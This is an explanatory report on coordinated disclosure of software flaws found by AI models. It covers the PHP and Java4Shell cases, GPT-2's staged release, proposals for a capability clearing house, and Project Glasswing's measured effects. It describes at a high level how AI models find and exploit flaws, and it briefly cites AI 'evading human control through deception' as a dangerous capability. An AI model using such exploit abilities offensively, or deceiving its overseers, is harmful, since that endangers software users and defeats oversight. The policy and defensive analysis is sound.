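On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a general process for critical flaws in widely used software. It was already working on several other significant flaws and expected the number to rise sharply within months. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its effects, and write and test a fix. They also run leading AI models against the fix to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
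2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, a hosting company might test a temporary defence, and a security company might write firewall rules.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plan are settled, the maintainers widen the circle to more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and continue to help while operators install it.

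Three criteria decide who gets early access: how far an organisation's work protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same test, and the maintainers make the final decision. Participants receive only what their job requires, which might be the traces an attack leaves in network logs for one and a working exploit for another.

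These criteria address some of the complaints about how Intel chose the insiders for Spectre and Meltdown. The second is especially useful because it favours distributors with a lot of packaging to do over companies that would just like to know first. It also helps small organisations in principle, since a volunteer packager may need more time than a large cloud company. But the maintainers can apply the criteria only to organisations they have heard of, and for PHP they needed OpenAI and Wiz to reach the large hosts.

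Warning parties in stages also reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose 10 parties know of a flaw for ten weeks and another 90 know for only the last week. That adds up to 190 party-weeks of secrecy, compared with 1,000 if all 100 had known from the start. If leaks occur at a steady rate per party per week, staging cuts the expected number by about four-fifths. About half of the remaining risk falls in the last week, so it makes sense to have the fix nearly ready before telling the other 90.

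OpenAI lists four reasons to reconsider the release date:

- Attackers are using the flaw.
- Information about it has leaked.
- A public patch has revealed it.
- Work on the fix has stalled in a way that puts users at greater risk.

The third reason applies to Dirty Frag, and the fourth would have applied to PHP in 2024 if anyone had recognised the danger. The first two were at issue on 20 October. The PHP team reconsidered its date after the leak, but Chainguard still disagreed with its decision. A list of reasons therefore needs a definition of what counts as an attack and a rule about who decides. It would also help to say in advance what happens to a member that acts alone, as the Linux procedure for hardware flaws does.

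OpenAI has asked for advice on how long disclosure periods should last, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. The right length for a disclosure period depends on how far publicly available AI tools lag behind the ones that found the flaw, which OpenAI is unusually well placed to track. Zorz notes that time may run short if the tools available to everyone, including attackers, are only slightly behind. A company that sells both kinds of model could test whether its public one finds the same bug and report the result to maintainers at the start of each case. That would give them a better basis for choosing a disclosure date than a fixed number of days.

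OpenAI has an interest in how such flaws are handled. It supplied the model that found the flaw, helped to organise the response, and is now proposing rules for the next one. Leaving the final decisions to the maintainers limits OpenAI's influence, but maintainers who depend on its models, staff and contacts may find it difficult to overrule the company.

### Governments inside the embargo

OpenAI and its partners told CISA about the PHP flaw before the public knew, along with two White House bodies, the National Cyber Director's office and the Super Intelligence Force, and some international partners they did not name. This was a clear change from how Spectre and Meltdown were handled.

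The PHP case fits Manion's argument for giving such agencies early notice. On the day of the release, CISA published a notice calling for immediate patching, and ENISA issued a joint statement. Governments also run many PHP sites, and some took theirs offline that day. There is no public account of what the officials did with their early notice before 20 October, so it is impossible to tell how much of this they could have done with a few hours' warning.

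OpenAI's order puts governments after the first group of technical defenders and before the wider circle of distributors and operators. That seems right for an agency that warns hospitals or power companies. It is more questionable for a government that also breaks into computers, since its intelligence services might want to use the flaw while it remains secret. The three criteria don't cover this, because an agency can have a protective role, need time to act and keep secrets well, and still share the flaw with colleagues who attack other countries. A fourth criterion could require recipients to use the information only for defence, as the Linux distributors' list already does, though a private group has no practical way to enforce that against a state.

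Choosing which governments to warn is also difficult. Congress complained that Chinese companies had early notice of Spectre and Meltdown. If an American company tells the White House first, other countries whose websites run the same software will complain that the US government had early notice. Applying the same criteria to comparable organisations abroad would mean warning some agencies that Washington distrusts, and each additional agency would mean more people knowing the secret.

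OpenAI's most radical question is whether governments or operators should use a flaw to install its patch on systems they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. If Talos is right that half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched, ordinary advisories will leave many of them exposed, and attackers can use an abandoned server to attack others. But a patch installed this way can break the site, and whoever installs it needs a reliable exploit, which could be stolen. OpenAI also sketches a permanent system that scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites directly. Owners could agree to such a service in advance, but running it without their agreement would go far beyond regaining access to one's own machines.

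### Java4Shell: a quieter release

On 17 November, 27 days after the PHP release, Calif published Java4Shell. Java runs much of the internal software of banks, airlines and telephone companies. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) says its researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and wrote the first working exploit in two more, for less than $200 in AI costs. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) identifies the AI tool as OpenAI's Codex.

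The mistake was in a faster decoder that Java's developers had written for certain processors. It decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Given one kind of malformed input, the decoder calculated a negative length for its output and then wrote 64 bytes, nearly all of them past the end of the space set aside. Java then rejected the input, but the neighbouring memory was already damaged. An attacker who had arranged that memory beforehand could take control of the server. Calif showed this without a password on several widely used products, including the login system Keycloak and the project tracker Jira.

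OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops the main version of Java, published an advisory that day. Oracle, the dominant vendor, released patched versions, and CISA called for immediate patching the same evening. Calif withheld the exploits for individual products until users had time to upgrade. Two days later, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the security companies GreyNoise, watchTowr and Cloudflare had seen probing and exploitation attempts, but no confirmed success.

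Accounts differ on whether Oracle's patch was an emergency release. In *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell’*, Greig (2026) places it in the company's November security update, which covered 652 flaws, according to Otto. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026) counts four Java updates in the 29 days up to 17 November, two of them unscheduled, but does not identify which two.

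The main differences between the cases are these:

| | PHP2Shell | Java4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to patch | 71 days | Probably under 27 days |
| Source of the patch | A small team at a non-profit project | OpenJDK and Oracle |
| Attack | Worked under default settings on one common kind of server | Needed different steps for each product, and worked only on certain processors |
| Calif's video of the exploit | The evening before the patch | The day of the patch |
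| First reported attack attempts | Four days before the patch | Within two days after it |
| Successful attacks confirmed at the time | None by the release | None by 19 November |

The estimate for Java relies on Calif's statement that it turned to Java after disclosing PHP2Shell. If that is literally true, Calif found and reported the flaw and the patch came out, all within four weeks, which would meet even Project Zero's future 30-day limit.

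Neither flaw led to a known mass attack. The main difference is that the days before the Java release were calmer, most likely because the flaw was kept secret for less time. There was less time for a leak, and Oracle could prepare its own builds without first sending the patch to a long chain of packagers. The Java mistake was also confined to one decoder, while PHP's developers had to search the whole language for theirs. Calif may also have learned from October, since it released a similar video but waited until users had a patch.

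How the exploit works matters more for the days after publication. An attacker targeting many Java products had to work out a separate attack for most of them, and Calif kept its attack methods private. Even so, Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo thought the technical barriers were "clearly surmountable", and AI agents had built most of Calif's later exploits almost on their own. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed.

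Java is built into other companies' products, and Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes two days after the flaw became public. Any notice they had was too short for them to finish. The calmer Java release left more of this work until after publication than the PHP release, whose organisers accepted a greater risk of a leak so that distributors could have fixes ready together.

That choice becomes riskier as attackers get faster at reading patches. Foojay reports that on the day before the Java release, Google's threat researchers described attackers using a tool called exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a patch, then writes and runs an exploit with no human involved. This is more direct evidence of automation by attackers than the laboratory demonstrations are, though it does not show how often they succeed. Users are unlikely to keep up: in a survey of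 300 US security leaders by Azul, a company that sells Java updates and wrote the Foojay article, only 19% kept at least 90% of their working Java installations on the latest security patch.

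## GPT-2 and the first proposals to treat AI capabilities like vulnerabilities

AI developers borrowed from vulnerability disclosure years before their models could find serious software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a text-writing model called GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI was worried about convincing fake text, which nobody could patch. Researchers argued about whether the comparison made sense, and in 2024 policy researchers used it to design a national reporting system for dangerous AI abilities.

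### Nine months of staged release

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several plausible paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI worried in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months, but set no date for releasing the rest.

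OpenAI adopted the plan it called staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The sizes and months below come from OpenAI's own account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), and the exact date of the last stage comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the versions with more of them generally wrote more coherent text.

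| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A better detector |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to learn from each version before releasing a stronger one, and to give everyone else time to adapt. Four institutions worked with the larger versions before the public could. Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use it, the University of Texas at Austin how to detect it, and the University of Oregon bias.

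Under the standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Unlike an embargo, which binds everyone to the same date, the agreement bound only the partners, and OpenAI could publish whenever it liked. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that each additional partner made a leak or theft more likely, which is the same problem CERT/CC describes for embargoes.

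### Replication before the last stage

The delay could work only until somebody else trained a similar model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated from cloud rental prices that a month of training would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. He compared the sudden release of such a model to publishing a zero-day and saw some value in the warning time. But a cost of $100,000 would not stop a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, and it would put the model out of reach of small organisations that wanted to defend themselves.

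In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-sized copy, but two master's students at Brown University did so before the end of the month. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000, as Howard had predicted, and noted that the students had no earlier experience with language models. Their copy was public for more than two months before OpenAI released its own. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

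Some people who could replicate GPT-2 chose not to publish a copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a replica but kept it private after talking to other researchers. In his *Addendum*, Leahy argues that even an imperfect copy could save someone computing time in building a better one. Rediscovery was quick, but it took six months for a rediscovered version to be released publicly, and persuasion accounted for part of that delay.

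No coordinator kept these groups in touch. The Brown students tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but failed, and Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could rarely find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model.

### What defenders could do without a patch

In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF called the comparison with software disclosure so broken that it was useless. It argued that there was no vendor to warn and that a period of silence would not reduce the risk, since powerful institutions would soon build their own models. It also objected that OpenAI had set no release date. Staged release partly addressed that last objection. The strength of the other two depends on whether anyone could use the extra time to reduce the harm.

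Researchers spent much of the staged release measuring the danger. In the Cornell surveys, people gave texts from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase from the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model, so the stages did inform the decision in this respect. The Middlebury team showed that, with further training, GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

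Detection was the closest thing to a fix. OpenAI's best detector correctly classified about 95% of texts, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and flag only 990 human-written ones.

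Attackers could also adapt. An earlier OpenAI detector was only 76% accurate on text from a version of GPT-2 retrained to write Amazon reviews. A software patch usually removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, but a forger can keep retraining a model until the detector misses its output.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's results contradict part of this. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and it outperformed a detector built on a GPT-2 of similar size. Training a detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 from each version in May. This was a sensible compromise because it gave defenders material to work with while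 keeping the generator private. But the Middlebury team needed the model itself to find out what an attacker might achieve by retraining it.

OpenAI also watched public forums for misuse. It saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no code or plans that went much beyond discussion. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". That finding is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. Attackers may have lacked interest, the early versions may have been too poor to be useful, or misuse may have gone undetected. Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not observe well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers, and thought the staged release would mainly affect less capable attackers.

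By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). That is about one 2,500th of what the Brown students' computing was worth. Looking back that year, Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, quoted a traders' saying about how hard timing is, even for someone who has correctly predicted the trend.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

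OpenAI's critics had borrowed from software security as well. Developers who published similar models argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments hold for software because of facts particular to it. They worried that people would wrongly use the comparison with software to justify openness, whereas EFF thought people were wrongly using it to justify secrecy.

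They ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication does little for attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or who cannot use it. It most helps those in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, as well as on how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

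Software does well on the last two. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Criminals can use AI to exploit habits that are even harder to replace. In one case, they used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and warning them about imitations does not give them an equally convenient alternative.

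The table applies the paper's factors to GPT-2 and to a model that finds software flaws. The paper was written before such models were a practical concern, so the last column goes beyond it.

| Factor | GPT-2 | A model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Well-funded ones, within months | Few at first; many once an open-weight model catches up |
| Can they use it? | Yes, with some programming and selection of the output | Increasingly, as models write the exploits too |
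| Would defenders get it anyway? | Large platforms could build their own | Large vendors might; volunteer maintainers could not |
| Who looks for a solution? | Universities and platforms | Vendors, maintainers and security companies |
| Is there an effective solution? | Only partial ones, such as detectors and checks on accounts | A patch for each flaw |
| Can everyone adopt it? | Only if people change how far they trust what they read | Quickly with automatic updates, slowly or never on many servers |

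The fifth factor makes the case for treating a capability like a vulnerability far stronger for the flaw-finding model than it was for GPT-2, because defenders who get the model early can find and remove particular mistakes, which nobody could do about fake news. On the sixth factor, Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about software, since many name servers remained unpatched after Kaminsky's disclosure.

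They would also have researchers set aside the common defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for setting norms but a poor guide to how long a delay will last, because that depends on what other groups do. The Brown students' release, for example, mattered to OpenAI's plan whether or not it was a good example to follow.

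The framework does not rule out a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could release defensive tools first, or circulate some tools only among scientists. Giving defenders early access to a model that finds flaws follows the same idea.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, turned the comparison into a design for a US institution. A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause serious harm but may also help with defence. The proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, has three roles:

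- **Finders** discover the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, contractors who test its models, independent researchers or government evaluators.
- **A coordinator**, preferably inside the US government, receives reports from all of them, judges how serious each one is and passes the important ones on.
- **Defenders** act on the reports. Each type of risk has a working group under a lead agency, which can bring in AI companies, cloud providers or specialists such as the firms that make DNA to order.

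A report would name the model and describe the tests, their results, the computing power used and the developer's planned safeguards. It would leave out the model's design and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competitor.

The paper is least specific about what should trigger a report. It borrows a definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Many of the interviewed experts thought such definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts might report everything to avoid liability, or report very little. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left the thresholds to a future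 standard, modelled on one that CISA uses to prioritize vulnerabilities. Unlike a software flaw, which is a specific mistake, a model's skill can grow in small steps that never look alarming individually, so the thresholds would be hard to set.

They illustrate the system with an imaginary case close to what happened in 2026:

1. Partway through training, a leading developer tests its model and finds that it can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
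2. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA.
3. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer protects the model better against theft and restricts its use.
4. Government agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in power, water and other essential systems, so that operators can patch them.
5. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, with minimal effect.

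The example's ending depends on assumptions it does not test. Suppose the infrastructure contains 1,000 flaws that the hostile model could find. If defenders find 90% of them and operators patch 80% of those within the year, 280 remain open, and an attacker may need only one. The paper budgets about $8 million a year for a coordinator with 15 staff handling between 100 and 1,000 reports about capabilities. That does not cover the separate reports, repairs and updates for each flaw such a model finds.

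A second example, about an AI tool that designs viruses, is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's hard cases. Defenders respond by checking who uses the tool, improving the screening of DNA orders and working on vaccines. Those measures could reduce the danger, but none removes it the way a patch removes a flaw.

The system also reverses the usual incentives to disclose. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product can press the vendor by threatening to publish. Here the most likely finder is the developer, which wants to sell the model and may lose money or reputation by reporting what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the law to press developers to report, through mandatory reports, penalties for omissions and protection for whistleblowers. They suggest time limits for reporting and cite the 72-hour limit in US law for major cyber incidents as a precedent. They do not specify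 when defenders' private notice ends and the developer may release the model.

### Warning or stopping

O'Brien and colleagues list pausing among many possible responses, citing a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called coordinated pausing. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops some of its work and notifies other developers, which stop related work too. They all resume only when they have adequate safeguards. A disclosure system gives defenders whatever time remains before someone else builds a similar model, and a joint pause could extend that time. However, every participant must trust its rivals to stop as well, and a developer outside the scheme can carry on. Even sharing test results was difficult in 2024 because, according to O'Brien and colleagues, companies feared that their intellectual property would leak and it was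 unclear whether sharing would break antitrust rules.

### What developers adopted

Early access for selected outsiders became the most influential part of the GPT-2 experiment, though its form changed. OpenAI had published the models themselves in steps and could not take any of them back. *Staged release* says the term later came to mean first offering a hosted model to a few users, or with some features switched off, then widening access as problems came to light. The post argues that this mattered little for small improvements but would matter more once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, fits that description.

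Hosting works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing it in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Governments also began to receive private warnings, as O'Brien and colleagues had wanted. OpenAI and its partners told the White House and CISA about the two PHP flaws before the public knew. But the warning covered only those flaws, and the companies decided which officials to tell.

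The independent institutions are mostly missing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself. O'Brien and colleagues hoped Congress would strengthen the executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

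Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but this did not lead to a joint pause. By August, Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP.

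## Project Glasswing: giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before other developers had anything as capable. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with its hacking abilities blocked.

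### What the model could do

Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

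The searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model's skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training for security work, so developers other than Anthropic were likely to achieve it the same way.

Outside tests support the main claim about Claude Mythos Preview, though some people suspected exaggeration. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the publicity "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. The model took over a simulated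 company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Epoch AI, a research group, compared about fifteen benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development.

### The terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Microsoft, Apple and Google make operating systems and browsers, Amazon Web Services rents out computing, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom make network equipment and chips, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security software. The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had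 already been using the model for several weeks.

| | Ordinary embargo | Project Glasswing at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What members receive | Details of one flaw | A model that can search any code they give it |
| What they may do | Prepare a fix or protect their users | Defensive work on their own and open-source software, including simulated attacks |
| What they share | Often patches and test results | Information and good practice, as far as they are able |
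| Who pays | Each member | Anthropic, for up to $100 million of use, and then the members |
| When it ends | On an agreed date | No date set |

The first two rows create an enforcement problem. If a member of an embargo leaks a flaw, the others usually find out, because the flaw becomes public. A member that misused Mythos Preview would be harder to catch, since a permitted test of its own network can look much like an attack on someone else's. If the member's account were closed, it would still know about the flaws it had already found.

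Members also need to act on the same day, as Kaminsky's group did, only when they share a flaw. Microsoft can fix a flaw that exists only in Windows without exposing Apple's users. Anthropic promised to publish the details of the flaws it reports itself within 135 days of reporting them.

Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on launch day, which made its claims hard to check. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the two match. Kaminsky had to tell more people the secret to win over sceptics on a conference call. A hash avoids that, but it proves only that Anthropic had written the document by April, not that the flaw is serious.

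Most of Anthropic's funding, the $100 million in credits, went towards searching for flaws. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which help maintainers deal with the results. Anthropic wrote in its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck by 22 May. The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

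Project Glasswing differs most from an embargo in having no end date. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but set no deadline for releasing the model. General release depended on new safeguards that would block the model's most dangerous outputs, not on whether the flaws had been patched. If the safeguards worked, the public could therefore get a model of this class while most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

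On 2 June Anthropic added approximately 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a test for membership that the launch announcement lacked: whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access. This is a more public standard than Intel offered in 2017, but Anthropic applied it alone and did not publish the new members' names. At launch it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

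### Measuring what members did with it

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records to measure the programme's effects. The data cover all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. For each flaw, Mosk identified the firms whose products it affected and, where possible, who had found it. Mosk then checked two catalogues of known attacks to see whether anyone had exploited it.

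The study follows 13 member firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. To estimate what would have happened without the model, Mosk compared their growth in disclosures with that of three other groups:

- The main group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's rules barred them before the launch and throughout the programme, so none could have joined later. They make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.
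- A second group consists of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel, Fortinet and five banks. Some may have joined in the June expansion, so this comparison ends in May.
- A third group adds Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars. Only nine of them had flaws in the data, and including them changed almost nothing.

Chinese firms had their own, weaker AI models, so the main comparison measures what access to Mythos Preview added to the AI tools already available. It assumes that without Project Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups.

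Relative to the Chinese firms, member firms disclosed about 120% more flaws in the six months after the launch, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The increase included both memory errors, which AI tools can confirm easily because they make a program crash, and flaws such as missing permission checks, which are harder to find because that requires understanding what the program is supposed to do.

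Most of the extra flaws were probably new finds rather than a backlog of old reports. Mosk checked this by looking at the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. For member firms, the median fell from 75 days to 22.

The firms' own teams found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before they had access to Mythos Preview, and 32 after. This increase is the clearest sign that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders rose by more, from 18 to 54 per firm each month. Some of those reports may have come from Anthropic or from other members using Mythos Preview, but many came from individuals with no stated employer, who did not have the model.

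### Fixing and outside researchers

The extra work did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it reported each flaw to the vendor and when the fix came out. Relative to other vendors, member firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, whose security teams lacked the model, still shipped a fix for the median flaw in member firms' software within a day of publication.

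These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so they would not show a backlog. The 13 firms together disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the second covers more organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many flaws were still unfixed. Mosk draws the same conclusion and treats the disclosure figures as a lower bound on what members discovered.

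Outside researchers, who often earn money from bug bounties, now had to compete with companies using a better tool on their own code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on member firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of non-member firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they appear to have switched to other firms' code rather than quit.

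If so, some of the benefit reached software that Project Glasswing did not cover. But the shift was small in absolute terms. A typical researcher who had concentrated on member firms reported about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of the shift may also continue a decline that began in 2025. While established researchers moved away, newcomers reported about four times as many flaws in member firms' code as before. Public AI tools plausibly helped them, in which case members faced more outside reports as well as more findings of their own.

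### How far to trust the estimates

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers rather than choosing members at random, and their security teams might have found many more flaws in 2026 even without the model. Two checks count against this explanation. The member firms' disclosures did not rise significantly faster than the Chinese firms' in the months before partners got the model, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

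A harder problem is that Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and when Mosk allowed for a separate jump starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview dropped from about 120% to 63%. That adjustment may overcorrect, because many partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so some of its effect would appear in the estimate for Opus 4.6.

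The comparison with the 26 large firms outside China gives a rise of only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. One reason is that it covers only April and May, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Another is that the comparison group probably included firms with access, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Mosk could not identify the 40-odd unnamed organisations that joined at launch, but Anthropic's May update names Cloudflare, one of the 26, as a partner.

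The Chinese group has its own weaknesses. Its firms are much smaller on average, and five of them, mostly makers of routers and phones, account for about two thirds of its flaws. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what researchers can tell people abroad. If officials had tightened those rules in April, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of access. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms published more flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them.

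Access very probably increased disclosures, and 40% to 120% is a fairer summary than 120% alone. This data does not show the benefits to some members. JPMorganChase, for example, had no CVE records, because a bank mostly repairs software that only it uses.

### Did attackers lose anything?

Attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws that member firms disclosed after the launch, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The table gives Mosk's estimates. A change marked "unclear" could easily be due to chance.

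| Member firms' flaws | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (unclear) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (unclear) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
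| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases to compare | No clear change |

A rise in the number of disclosed flaws could by itself produce the fall of about two thirds in the first row, even if defenders prevented no attacks. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them, or 1.5%. If the firms then disclose 1,000 flaws a month and attackers still exploit six, the share drops to 0.6%. Flaws found by scanning code will tend to lower the share in this way, because many exploited flaws become public only when somebody detects the attack.

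Mosk accepts this explanation and calls the decline suggestive. The unchanged number is still useful evidence, because publishing so many more flaws could have helped attackers and there is no sign that it did. But exploited flaws are rare, so the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Defenders may also have fixed flaws that attackers would have found later. That benefit would take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of their summer 2026 exploits before the launch.

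These findings don't measure whether users became safer, because Mosk observed when vendors released patches, not when users installed them. If a company releases twice as many patches and a customer installs them as slowly as before, the customer has more publicly known holes at any one time, even though the newest version of the software is better. Attacks that use those holes may not appear in a catalogue within three months.

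### Who was left out

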